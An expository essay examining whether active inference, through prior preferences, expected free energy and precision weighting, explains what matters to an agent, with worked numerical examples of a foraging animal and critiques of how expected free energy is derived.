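# Active inference and caring: whether prior preferences and precision weighting explain what matters to a system

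## What caring is and what active inference is

Active inference is a family of mathematical models of perception, learning and action. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have developed it since the mid-2000s, first as a theory of the brain and later as a theory of living things in general. An agent in these models has a probability distribution over what it will sense and what causes those sensations. It perceives by revising its beliefs to fit what it senses, and it acts by changing the world so that what it senses fits what it expects. Some of those expectations work as goals, so some advocates think the framework explains why certain things matter to a creature, as well as how the creature predicts them.

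The relevance problem is how an agent picks out what bears on its situation without examining everything it knows. A hungry fox crossing a field does not respond to the temperature of the soil, the number of fence posts or a tractor running two fields away. When a vole rustles in the grass, the fox stops, turns its head and crouches, even though the rustle is much quieter than the tractor. An hour after a good meal, it might have walked straight past the same sound. The fox did not check everything around it against its hunger before responding, because the vole would have escaped in that time.

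### The frame problem, narrow and broad

Researchers in artificial intelligence found the relevance problem while working on a smaller one. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe the effects of actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates their difficulty with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. If someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden, anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue. But the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour.

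The obvious repair is to add "frame axioms", which state what each action leaves unchanged, such as that moving an object doesn't change its colour or that painting it doesn't change its position. With M actions and N properties this takes almost M × N axioms, so a modest world of 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs nearly 100,000 of them. The frame problem in its narrow form is how to express which facts stay the same after an action without writing out all these axioms. Logicians wanted a default rule that a property persists unless there is evidence that it changed. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. They therefore built logics in which it can, and by now they have more or less solved the narrow problem.

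Philosophers including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor saw a broader problem behind it. Suppose a robot takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard. It has to update its record of where the cup is, and if a spoon was resting in the cup, it has to update the spoon's location too. The room temperature and the teapot have stayed as they were. A robot with anything like human knowledge cannot recheck every fact each time it turns a motor. It could update only the facts that its action directly concerns, as most symbolic programs did. That takes little computation, but it misses the spoon, and the robot has no way to tell whether it has missed anything.

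The robot needs to consider only what is relevant, but what is relevant changes with the job. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, the bare patch of shelf matters. A programmer might list which facts count in which contexts, but the robot would then have to recognise the context, which it could do only by picking out the relevant features of its situation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw an infinite regress here. Rules of thumb do not obviously stop the regress. According to *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a heuristic needs a defined goal, a set of available actions and some judgement of which past cases the present one resembles, and an agent that has all of these has already sorted the relevant from the irrelevant.

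The philosopher John Haugeland liked an example that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel devised in 1960. A translation program meets the sentence "The box was in the pen" and must decide whether "pen" means a playpen or a fountain pen. The program may well store the sizes of boxes and both kinds of pen, but it has trouble working out that size is what settles this case. If an earlier sentence mentioned missing microfilm, the box might be tiny enough to fit in a fountain pen. In a 2006 interview, Eurozine's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland judged that a generation of work on this problem had produced results "never better than dismal".

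### Giving a damn

In his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". *Haugeland’s understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) reconstructs his reasoning. To follow a story, a reader has to grasp why guilt, folly, self-respect or death would matter to the people in it. These can matter only to a being that cares who it is, over time and as a whole. On this view, a computer that stored every fact would still lack what makes some of them matter.

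This has not held up as a prediction about performance, since language models now routinely resolve such ambiguities. Lemelin gives the example of a raincoat that someone left in the bathtub "because it was still wet", where ChatGPT had no difficulty saying that the coat was wet and the tub was not. Lemelin accepts this but still defends Haugeland, arguing that a system can arrive at the right reading while nothing is at issue for it. Others think understanding is just competent use of language, and the dispute is unresolved. Whichever side is right, a system's ability to pick out what people find relevant does not show that anything matters to it.

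The reverse idea, that things are relevant to an agent *because* it cares about something, is still a serious proposal about animals. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) argue in *The Problem of Meaning* that an organism's needs and concerns structure what it perceives from the start, so it doesn't have to register neutral facts and then work out which of them count. The hungry fox hears the rustle as a possible meal. Miracchi (2020) makes a similar but more tentative suggestion in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, that it may be impossible to explain intelligent action without felt desire and concern, such as a parent's for a child.

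Caring may well be necessary for relevance without being enough for it. Hunger narrows what is relevant to the fox, but the fox still has to connect a faint noise in the grass with hunger, and not connect the tractor with it. Saying that the fox cares about food does not explain how it does that.

"Caring" also needs defining, since in ordinary speech it suggests kindness. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) adopts a definition from Patricia Benner and Judith Wrubel, who write on nursing: to care is to have people, events and things matter to you, some more than others. The definition is morally neutral, and Rousse notes that drug cartels care about their operations just as Médecins Sans Frontières does. Haugeland's version is more demanding because it requires concern with who one is, which a fox might not have. Kiverstein and colleagues set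 the minimum much lower, at an organism's concern for its own continued existence. Active inference has the best chance of explaining caring in this minimal sense, so it is fair to start there.

Anyone who offers a model of caring in this sense has three questions to answer.

- **Does it select what matters?** The fox attends to the rustle and ignores the fence posts. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the hard part was working out that bananas and mandolins were worth looking up.
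- **Does it move the system to act?** A fox that classified the rustle correctly as food and then stood there, starving, would be a good detector of voles and a poor example of caring about them.
- **Are the stakes the system's own?** A thermostat responds to one feature of a room out of thousands, and it switches on the boiler when that feature goes wrong. If the house freezes, the householder is the one who loses. Kiverstein and colleagues want an agent that is the source of its own values and needs, for which things go well or badly whether or not an observer is there to judge.

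The thermostat shows that the answers can come apart. It does tolerably well on selecting and acting, and it has no stakes at all.

### The terms of the theory

A *generative model* is a probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes. An agent uses it to infer causes and to predict the results of its actions. The fox's model might cover rustles, voles and wind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at any moment the nearby grass contains a vole with probability 0.2 and only wind with probability 0.8. A vole makes a rustle with probability 0.9, and wind alone makes one with probability 0.1. The probability of a rustle is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

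*Surprisal* is minus the natural logarithm of an observation's probability under the model. For the rustle it is −ln 0.26, about 1.35. For silence, which has probability 0.74, it is about 0.30. Surprisal is not a feeling. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) gives the example of a fish out of water, which is surprising in this technical sense because a fish that stayed there would soon die. A human body temperature far from 37 °C is surprising in the same way.

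To calculate surprisal exactly, an agent has to sum over every possible hidden cause. That is easy with two causes and hopeless in a real field. *Variational free energy* is a quantity that the agent can compute and that is never lower than surprisal, so it can minimise that instead. Write $o$ for the observation, $s$ for the hidden cause, $p$ for the generative model and $q(s)$ for the agent's current belief about the cause. Then

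$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\left[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\right]$$

The agent has both ingredients, its own belief and its own model. Now $p(o,s)$ equals $p(s \mid o)\,p(o)$, so the expression splits in two:

$$F = D_{KL}\left[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\right] - \ln p(o)$$

The last term is the surprisal. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's belief is from the exact answer given by Bayes' theorem. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprisal.

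Suppose the fox has just heard the rustle but still has its old belief, 0.2 for a vole. Its free energy is then about 1.86. If it moves to the Bayesian answer, 0.18/0.26 or roughly 0.69 for a vole, its free energy falls to 1.35, which is the surprisal. Further thought cannot lower it, but the fox can still act to change what it senses next. In this sense, Pezzulo and colleagues treat perception and action as two ways of reducing free energy. Perception reduces the divergence, and action brings about observations that are more probable under the model.

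In this example, silence has lower surprisal than a rustle, so a fox that only minimised surprisal could do so by walking out of earshot, even though it would stay hungry. To avoid this, the theory's proponents let some of the model's probabilities stand for what the animal seeks, whether or not it usually gets it. Being well fed then counts as "probable" for a fox, even in a bad winter. These probabilities are the prior preferences, and active inference's whole account of caring depends on them.

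A *policy* is a sequence of actions an agent could take, such as waiting, creeping forward and pouncing. The agent ranks policies by expected free energy, a score that combines how far a policy's outcomes are likely to be from the agent's preferences with how ambiguous its observations are likely to be. A *Markov blanket* is the set of states through which a system's inside and outside affect each other. In a simplified picture of a bacterium, the blanket consists of the surface receptors through which the surroundings affect the cell's interior and the motors through which the interior affects the surroundings.

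### The claim, and what could count against it

In its strongest form, the claim is that an organism's caring consists in correcting departures from the states in which it stays alive and does well. On this view, those states are probable under the organism's generative model, and it acts to make its observations probable. Precision, the estimated reliability of a signal, determines how much weight each signal gets, so a hungry fox gives weight to sounds that might be food. A single calculation determines both which signals count and what the organism does. Because the preferred states are the conditions of the organism's own survival, the account also seems to explain why something is at stake for it.

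Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, simulated a forager on a six-by-six grid with one food tile and one water tile. Its reserves of food and water run down at every step. Drinking means going under water, which uses up oxygen, and the agent dies if any of the three runs out. When a need becomes urgent, the program can make the signal about that need more reliable, at the expense of the signals about the other two, or it can strengthen the agent's preference for food or water. With neither response, agents survived on average 56 per cent of a 120-step episode. More reliable signals alone raised this to 83 per cent, and both responses together raised it to 94 per cent. Stronger preferences alone gave 67 per cent, a gain too small to distinguish from no effect in this experiment.

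The two halves of the claim are separable, and a system that has both balances competing needs fairly well. But the forager chooses among three needs that its programmers listed in advance, and its "death" is a threshold at which they end the episode. The result therefore bears on how a system selects and acts, but not on whether anything is at stake for it.

Judging evidence like this also requires distinguishing the *free energy principle* from active inference models. The principle is the claim that any system that persists as a distinct thing can be described as keeping its surprisal low. Active inference models are particular models built on that idea, each with its own generative model. Kiverstein and colleagues point out that the principle covers a pair of swinging pendulums. Each pendulum can be described as inferring the other's state, but that is only a description, because a pendulum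 cannot change its relation to its surroundings. They contrast the pendulums with a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards nutrients by minimising expected free energy.

Proponents of the free energy principle do not present it as something an experiment could refute. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) likens it to the principle of least action in physics, which does not tell anyone how to throw a ball but provides what is needed to simulate a particular throw. A modeller has a theory that could be false only after committing to a specific generative model. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) also treats the principle as untestable, but argues that it differs from least action, which physicists would have dropped as a curiosity if most physical systems had turned out not to obey it. The paper describes the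 free energy principle as more like a theorem, a correspondence between two mathematical descriptions of any system that has a Markov blanket and has settled into a steady state.

On either view, the principle alone cannot show that a fox cares about anything. An argument that goes from the fox's persistence to low surprisal, then to preferred states, and then to concerns would also give concerns to the pendulum. The case for active inference as an account of caring therefore has to rest on the particular models. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) records that some critics doubt even these are testable in practice, because their predictions may differ too little from those of rival theories.

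A specific model can at least be shown to be wrong. Grimbly and colleagues' first results, from eleven grid layouts, suggested that stronger preferences help most where survival is hardest. They then fixed their analysis in advance and tested 72 new layouts. Stronger preferences improved survival on average across all 72, but on the 24 hardest, where the benefit should have been greatest, the measured effect was −0.008 of an episode, indistinguishable from zero.

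## Writing preferences into a model and scoring actions by them

A model has to be written down to be specific enough to be wrong. When the world has only a few possible states, this means filling in a few tables of numbers and running a fixed calculation on them. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) derives the whole procedure and lists simulations that use it, including simulations of reading, impulsive choice and the video game Doom. Preferences enter the calculation at a single step, and the other numbers describe how the world works.

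### Filling in the tables

Suppose an animal in a clearing can walk to an orchard, a sealed shelter or a signpost, and doesn't know whether the ground beyond the next ridge is marsh or dry. For a real animal, the signpost might be a rock with a view. All the numbers here are invented.

The modeller starts by listing the hidden states, the outcomes and the actions. Each hidden state combines one of four places with one of two terrains, which gives eight states. Each outcome combines whether the animal ends up fed or hungry with which sign it sees (marsh, dry ground or none). The actions are the three walks.

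The likelihood table, called A in the literature, gives the probability of each outcome in each state. The animal gets food with probability 0.8 at the orchard, whatever the terrain, and with probability 0.01 everywhere else. At the signpost it always sees the sign that matches the terrain, and elsewhere it sees no sign.

The transition tables, called B, give the probability of each next state for each current state, with a separate table for each action. In this example, walking to the orchard always gets the animal there and never changes the terrain. The modeller also needs a starting belief, which here is that the animal is certainly in the clearing and that marsh and dry ground each have probability 0.5. Together these tables make up the generative model.

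Then the modeller writes down the prior preferences, P*(o). In this example, P*(fed) is 0.9, P*(hungry) is 0.1, and the three possible sights have equal probability. Like the fox's preference for being well fed, these numbers are not forecasts. Da Costa and colleagues call them an optimism bias in the agent's model and define a preference as "simply something an agent (believes it) is likely to work towards". The modeller has to supply the preferences in advance. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) points out that agents of this kind cannot in general learn what they should do, though there are exceptions.

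The model can now predict the outcomes of each policy, which here is a single walk. If the animal walks to the orchard, the transition table places it there, and the likelihood table gives probabilities of 0.8 for fed and 0.2 for hungry. At the shelter, the probabilities are 0.01 for fed and 0.99 for hungry. They are the same at the signpost, where each sign is also equally likely.

### From predictions to a choice

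Expected free energy, G, turns these predictions into one number for each policy, and lower is better. One standard way to write it adds risk to ambiguity:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\left[q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P^*(o)\right]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\left[H\left[p(o \mid s)\right]\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here $q(o \mid \pi)$ and $q(s \mid \pi)$ are the outcomes and states that the agent predicts under policy $\pi$. Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. Ambiguity uses the entropy $H$, the average surprisal of a distribution, to measure how unpredictable the outcomes remain even when the agent knows exactly which state it is in.

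For food in the orchard, the risk is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04. The ambiguity is about 0.50, because an animal that knows it is in the orchard still can't tell whether it will eat, and G is therefore 0.54. For the shelter, the risk is 2.22 and the ambiguity is 0.06, so G is 2.28.

The other common way to write G uses preferences and information:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\left[\ln P^*(o)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\left[D_{KL}\left[q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi)\right]\right]$$

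The first term is minus the expected log preference. The second subtracts the expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects the outcome to move its beliefs about the hidden state. In the orchard, the first term is 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303, which is again 0.54. The information gain is zero because eating or going hungry there doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the terrain.

The two expressions always agree. Risk equals minus the expected log preference, minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. Adding ambiguity gives minus the expected log preference, minus the amount by which the entropy of the outcomes exceeds the ambiguity. That excess is the part of the unpredictability that comes from not knowing the state, and it equals the average logarithm of $p(o \mid s)/q(o \mid \pi)$. By Bayes' theorem, this ratio equals $q(s \mid o, \pi)/q(s \mid \pi)$, whose average logarithm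 is the expected information gain. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, gives the full proof.

The signpost leaves the animal as hungry as the shelter does, which contributes 2.28 to G, but it removes the animal's uncertainty about the terrain. Going from a probability of 0.5 to certainty is an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69, so G is 2.28 − 0.69 = 1.59.

These figures omit the constant ln 3, which equal preference for the three sights adds to every policy without affecting the choice. Spreading the preference equally does matter, though. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats having no preference about a variable as preferring whatever the agent predicts. Under that convention the sights add no risk, the signpost's score no longer reflects that it settles the question, and the score goes back to 2.28. "The animal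 doesn't mind which sign it sees" can therefore mean that it prefers all the signs equally, which gives it a reason to look, or that it prefers whichever it predicts, which doesn't.

A softmax turns the scores into choice probabilities:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-G(\pi')}}$$

For the three walks, $e^{-G}$ is 0.580, 0.102 and 0.204. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.65 for the orchard, 0.12 for the shelter and 0.23 for the signpost. Many models first multiply G by a precision, which sets how strongly the scores affect the agent's choice. Here the precision is 1.

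Now swap the two food preferences, so that P*(fed) is 0.1 and P*(hungry) is 0.9, and leave every other number alone.

| Policy | Chance of being fed | G | Choice probability | G after the swap | Choice probability after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.06 |
| Shelter | 0.01 | 2.28 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Signpost | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.23 | −0.57 | 0.63 |

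When the animal is given a preference for hunger instead of food, the orchard ranks last. Scores can be negative, since only the differences between them matter. The calculation works equally well for any P*(o). The sealed shelter resembles the "dark room" that critics of the framework often raise, a place where nothing surprising ever happens. In the first version of the example, the animal tends to avoid the shelter only because someone assigned 0.9 to "fed". The procedure explains how an animal with that preference comes to favour the orchard, but not why it should have that preference.

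### Choices left to the modeller

The size of the preference probabilities matters as well as their order. If P*(fed) rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the animal avoids hunger more strongly, so its probability of choosing the orchard rises from 0.65 to 0.93 and its probability of choosing the signpost falls from 0.23 to 0.05. If P*(fed) is 0.5, the animal is indifferent to food and picks the signpost half the time. The two preference probabilities therefore determine both how much the animal minds hunger and how curious it is.

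The modeller can also attach preferences to hidden states instead of outcomes. The risk then compares the states that the agent predicts with the states that it prefers. This can improve an action's score when its consequences get worse. If the modeller writes a preference of 0.9 for *being in the orchard*, the orchard scores −ln 0.9 plus its ambiguity, for a total of about 0.61. If the trees stop bearing and the chance of food there drops to 0.01, the animal's risk doesn't change, but its ambiguity falls because hunger is now nearly certain. The score improves to 0.16. With preferences over outcomes, the same change would raise G from 0.54 to 2.28. A sensible modeller would count being well fed as a hidden state of the body and prefer that, but this relies on the modeller's knowledge that the animal goes to the orchard for food.

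Champion and colleagues compare defining preferences over states with defining them over outcomes. Preferences over states never conflict with the rest of the model, whereas preferences over outcomes sometimes do. But a modeller needs a complete model before there are any states to prefer. In systems that learn their own states with neural networks, those states may be too tangled for anyone to say which ones are good.

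When a policy lasts several steps, the agent adds up G over the steps, as *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) sets out. The modeller's third choice is whether to use one fixed preference distribution throughout or write one for each step. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) gives the preferences a time index so that they can differ between steps. With the 0.9 preference at both steps, staying in the orchard for two steps scores 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.09, and visiting the signpost and then the orchard scores 1.59 + 0.54 = 2.13, so the animal would rather stay and eat.

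Suppose instead that the preference applies only at the second step, with fed and hungry equally good at the first. Both policies now score 0.69 on preferences at the first step, but the information gained at the signpost cancels this for looking first. Staying in the orchard scores 1.24 and looking first scores 0.54, so the animal prefers to look by two to one, though only the timing of its preference has changed. The information lowers G even though, in these tables, the terrain has no effect on the orchard and what the animal learns at the signpost never helps it to eat.

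The number of policies also grows exponentially with the number of steps, so three actions over ten steps already give 59,049 of them, and practical systems have to search selectively. Another difficulty is that a policy in this sense is a fixed sequence of actions, so later actions cannot depend on what the agent observes along the way. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, describe a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. The agent would do well to enter and then take whichever passage is open. But G as defined above scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately, and each risks meeting the obstacle. The route therefore scores worse than it should, and the agent may take a long safe detour. One remedy, called sophisticated inference, searches a tree of possible observations and plans a separate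 response to each.

### What justifies the score

Advocates of G claim more than that it produces sensible behaviour. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) treats preferred outcomes as prior beliefs and gets planning from a prior that favours paths with low expected free energy. If G followed from the free energy principle, concern would need no separate source, because a hungry animal's pull towards the orchard and its interest in the signpost would both follow from one fact about things that persist.

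The usual argument for this is a reductio, which *Active inference* (2019) describes as heuristic. Suppose that a free-energy-minimising agent did not believe that it would select policies that minimise expected free energy. It would then infer, and pursue, policies that do not minimise free energy, which contradicts the assumption that it is a free-energy-minimising agent.

Even someone who accepts every step of this needs to know what the free energy of a future *is*, since the observations that would fix it have not happened yet. The argument takes for granted that the answer is G. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, checked. They asked that any free energy of the future keep two properties of the ordinary kind. It should measure the divergence between the agent's belief about causes and its generative model, and it should never be lower than the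 expected surprisal. They found a quantity that meets both conditions, and it is not G. In the notation used here, with $\tilde{p}$ for the model after the modeller has built the preferences into it, the two compare as follows:

$$\text{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln q(s \mid o) - \ln \tilde{p}(o,s)\right] \qquad G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln q(s \mid \pi) - \ln \tilde{p}(o,s)\right]$$

FEF is Millidge and colleagues' "free energy of the future". It uses the belief the agent will have after seeing the outcome, while G uses the belief it has before. G therefore equals FEF minus the expected information gain, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that G includes curiosity by construction. They add that FEF discourages exploration, because information gain appears as a penalty when FEF is written in terms of the likelihood.

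In the orchard example, adding the 0.69 back returns the signpost to 2.28, level with the shelter, so the animal has no reason either to look or to avoid looking. The signpost and the shelter have the same expected surprisal under P*, yet under G the animal picks the signpost twice as often. The principle that systems keep their surprisal low does not by itself explain that difference.

A fair reply is that looking now can lower surprisal later if what the animal learns helps it to eat. Millidge and colleagues think a principled account of exploration would probably have to capture this effect by modelling linked time steps and learning together, which they leave for future work. They restrict their result to discrete-time models and allow that a deeper connection may exist in the continuous-time version of the theory.

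They offer a replacement, the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires. It keeps the information term, and it becomes ordinary free energy once the observation arrives, so one quantity serves for both perceiving and planning. If the agent updates its beliefs exactly, the replacement reduces to the risk term of G, without the ambiguity term. The three walks then score 0.04, 2.22 and 1.53, and the orchard's share rises from 0.65 to 0.75. Both scores rank the walks in the same order, but the principle does not determine which one an animal should use.

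Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, reaches a similar conclusion. He observes that the free energy principle does not specify a precise definition of expected free energy, and builds an active inference agent without it. The agent perceives and acts by minimising a single divergence between its predictions and its model. For perception, this divergence equals variational free energy. For action, it differs by an entropy term from a version of expected free energy that the literature has not used. If Kenny is right, active inference needs neither expected free energy nor the free energy principle as its foundation.

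The point about G is no longer very controversial. Champion and colleagues report that the field now recognises variational and expected free energy as very different quantities, and the papers they cite for this include one by Friston and his collaborators.

### Preferences that the model cannot hold

Champion and colleagues ask whether the different ways of writing G can all come from one definition. One difficulty is that some derivations need preferences over both outcomes and states, linked by the agent's likelihood table, and some preferences over outcomes have no matching preference over states. For example, if there are two states, and one produces an outcome with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, no mixture of them can satisfy a preference of 0.8 for that outcome. Solving for the matching preference over states gives 2 for one state and −1 for the other, which are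 not probabilities.

The orchard example has the same defect. Even in the best place in its world, the animal is fed with probability 0.8, but P*(fed) is 0.9. To match 0.9, the animal would need a preference of about 1.13 for the orchard and −0.13 for everywhere else. This doesn't make any of the scores above wrong. Champion and colleagues stress that working systems can use either kind of preference without trouble, and the conflict appears only when the theory requires both.

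No belief about where the animal will be, combined with what it knows about those places, could yield 0.9, which tells against the idea that a preference is just another belief in the model that does the predicting. The number works only as a target outside the generative model, and Champion and colleagues treat it that way. They also examine an older version of the theory, in which the target shares both the model's likelihood and its inferences from outcomes back to states. They prove that the preferences over states must then equal the agent's ordinary prior over states, so such an animal would prefer to be wherever it already expected to be. More recent presentations drop the assumption that the target shares both, so the agent has one distribution for what it expects and another for what it seeks.

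The other difficulty is justifying G. If G means risk over states plus ambiguity, it can be derived from the assumption that the agent aims to reach its preferred states, but the information form of G does not follow from this version. If G means risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, every standard form follows, but Champion and colleagues find no rigorous argument for starting there. The first version is never lower than the second, and a reason to minimise the first is not automatically a reason to minimise the second. The formula that gives the signpost its credit therefore lacks a derivation.

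Champion and colleagues discuss one case in which all the forms coincide, which Friston and his collaborators set out in the paper that likens the free energy principle to least action. It covers systems with almost no random fluctuation, in which each state produces its own distinctive outcome, so ambiguity vanishes. Friston and his collaborators acknowledge that the ambiguity term is then redundant as a description, but they keep it in applications so that the agent seeks out unambiguous situations. The principle therefore supports G most clearly in a world where the orchard either always feeds the animal or never does, unlike the world of real foragers.

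### Planning as ordinary inference

In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) try to reunite perceiving and planning under one kind of inference by changing the model and leaving variational free energy as it is. They add the preferences and three "epistemic priors" to the model. These priors favour, respectively, plans that keep many future states open, states whose observations are predictable, and observations from which the agent would learn something about how its world is set up. They prove that minimising ordinary free energy on this enlarged model minimises the expected G of the agent's plans plus a penalty for changing its beliefs.

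They tested this on a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of the two arms and a cue off the direct route that shows which arm. Over 200 episodes, agents with the epistemic priors visited the cue every time and always found the reward. Agents with the same preferences but without those priors never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time, as they would by guessing. In a larger grid world, where an agent has to find a key and unlock a door, agents succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes with or without the epistemic priors, because ordinary movement revealed everything they needed to know.

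The method is useful for building such agents, since it ran on a problem too large for the standard table-based programs. It is weaker as a derivation of curiosity. Nuijten and his co-authors say that the priors "are not chosen to encode intuitive a priori preferences" and that they constructed them to produce G. The priors also depend on the beliefs that the agent is still working out, so the calculation has to be repeated until both settle. The extra ingredient that Millidge and colleagues found in the score is now in the model. The agent can choose actions by inference alone, but only because someone has included an interest in information among its assumptions.

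*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, starts from plain inference on a model with preferences and lists the entropy terms that a modeller has to add to reach planning by G. One group of terms makes the agent plan without counting on lucky events that its actions cannot bring about. The other adds the concern with risk, ambiguity and information that makes the result active inference rather than another planning method.

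They tested the variants on RockSample, a benchmark in which an agent on a four-by-four grid can check distant rocks, collect the good ones for a reward, or leave for a smaller fixed reward. A rock is as likely to be bad as good, so collecting one unchecked loses reward on average. The agent with all the terms checked the rocks, collected 98.7 per cent of the good ones and averaged a reward of 4.01. Every other variant went straight to the exit for a reward of 1.00, including one that had some of the information terms but not the one for learning about the rocks. The available rewards were the same for every variant, but only the agent with that last term found out which rocks were good.

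## Setting precision, and what it does to attention

The animal in the clearing trusts its eyes completely, so if it sees the marsh sign, it concludes that there is marsh. Real senses are less reliable, and their reliability changes. A fox hears well on a still night and badly in a gale. An agent therefore has to estimate how far to trust each signal. In active inference, that estimate is the signal's *precision*, the inverse of its variance. The more widely readings scatter around the true value, the lower their precision.

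Suppose an animal expects its body temperature to be 37 °C, with a precision of 4, and its internal sensors report 39 °C. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the best estimate is an average of the two figures weighted by their precisions:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{4 \times 37 + \Pi \times 39}{4 + \Pi}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the precision of the sensors. The estimate is 37.4 if $\Pi$ is 1 and 38.6 if it is 16. We can get the same estimate by starting from the expected 37 and adding a fraction of the *prediction error*, the 2 degrees by which the report differs from the expectation. That fraction is the sensors' share of the total precision, which is one fifth when $\Pi$ is 1 and four fifths when it is 16.

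Engineers combine instrument readings in the same way. The calculation matters for caring because an animal that prefers a body temperature of 37 °C will act on the gap between 37 and its estimate. That gap is 0.4 degrees with poor sensors and 1.6 degrees with good ones, so the same reading could lead an animal with good sensors to move into the shade and one with poor sensors to stay in the sun.

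### Where precision enters a model

In a model built from tables, sensory precision controls how sharply the likelihood table separates one state from another. The fox's original table gave a rustle a probability of 0.9 if the cause was a vole and 0.1 if it was wind, and hearing a rustle raised the fox's belief in a vole to 0.69. A modeller can make the fox trust its ears less by raising every entry in the table to a power below 1 and rescaling so that the probabilities still add up to 1. A power of ½ softens the two entries to 0.75 and 0.25, and the rustle then raises the fox's belief only to 0.43. A power of 2 sharpens them to 0.99 and 0.01, and the belief rises to 0.95.

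Beliefs about change have a precision too. *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* separates sensory noise from volatility, which is uncertainty about how the world develops from one moment to the next. An animal that has just been running can't assume that its temperature is still what it was. Before the run, its expectation has a precision of 4, which is a variance of 0.25. If the run adds 0.75 to the variance, both the variance and the precision become 1. A report of 39 from sensors with precision 1 now moves the estimate from 37 to 38, instead of to 37.4. The estimate moves further because the animal is less certain of its old belief, even though its sensors are no more precise.

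Policy precision, written γ (gamma), multiplies the scores before the softmax turns them into choice probabilities. The earlier example used γ = 1. Here are the choice probabilities for the three walks with the original preferences and two other values of γ.

| Policy | G | Choice probability, γ = 0.25 | γ = 1 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Shelter | 2.28 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
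| Signpost | 1.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.015 |

With gamma at 0.25 the animal wanders almost at random, and with gamma at 4 it nearly always goes to eat. The ranking of its three options stays the same, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number cannot reorder them. Gamma also doesn't affect whether the ranking is good. If the modeller swaps the food preferences so that the animal seeks hunger, then with gamma at 4 it goes to the signpost 94 per cent of the time and almost never to the orchard.

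### Looking for confidence in the brain

An agent can infer gamma as well as use it. The rule in Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, amounts to

$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha}{1 + D}$$

where D is the divergence that the agent expects between the outcomes it is heading for and the outcomes it prefers, and α is a constant that differs from person to person. With α at 8, gamma is 8 if the agent expects exactly what it prefers, 4 if D is 1, and 2 if D is 3. Gamma therefore measures confidence of a particular sort, namely confidence that one's own course of action will end well by one's own lights.

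Schwartenbeck and his colleagues thought dopamine might carry this quantity. They gave 26 volunteers a gambling game in a brain scanner and analysed the 24 who responded reliably. Each game opened with a small offer, either 9 to 15 pence or 29 to 35 pence, which the player could accept straight away or hold out on. While the player waited, the offer could stay, disappear for good or turn into 80 pence. A game had four or eight steps, and with each one the offer became more likely to disappear and less likely to turn into 80 pence. The volunteers practised for an hour beforehand so that their choices in the scanner would reflect planning, not learning.

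Players sensibly waited longer when the offer in hand was small. The team compared two models of their choices. In one, as active inference implies, players seek preferred outcomes while also keeping a range of outcomes open. In the other, they only maximise expected winnings. The active inference model was better with a probability above 0.99, but that figure measures certainty about which model is better, not by how much. The active inference model explained 81 per cent of the variance in choices, compared with 78 per cent for its rival. For individual players, it explained from 14 to 98 per cent.

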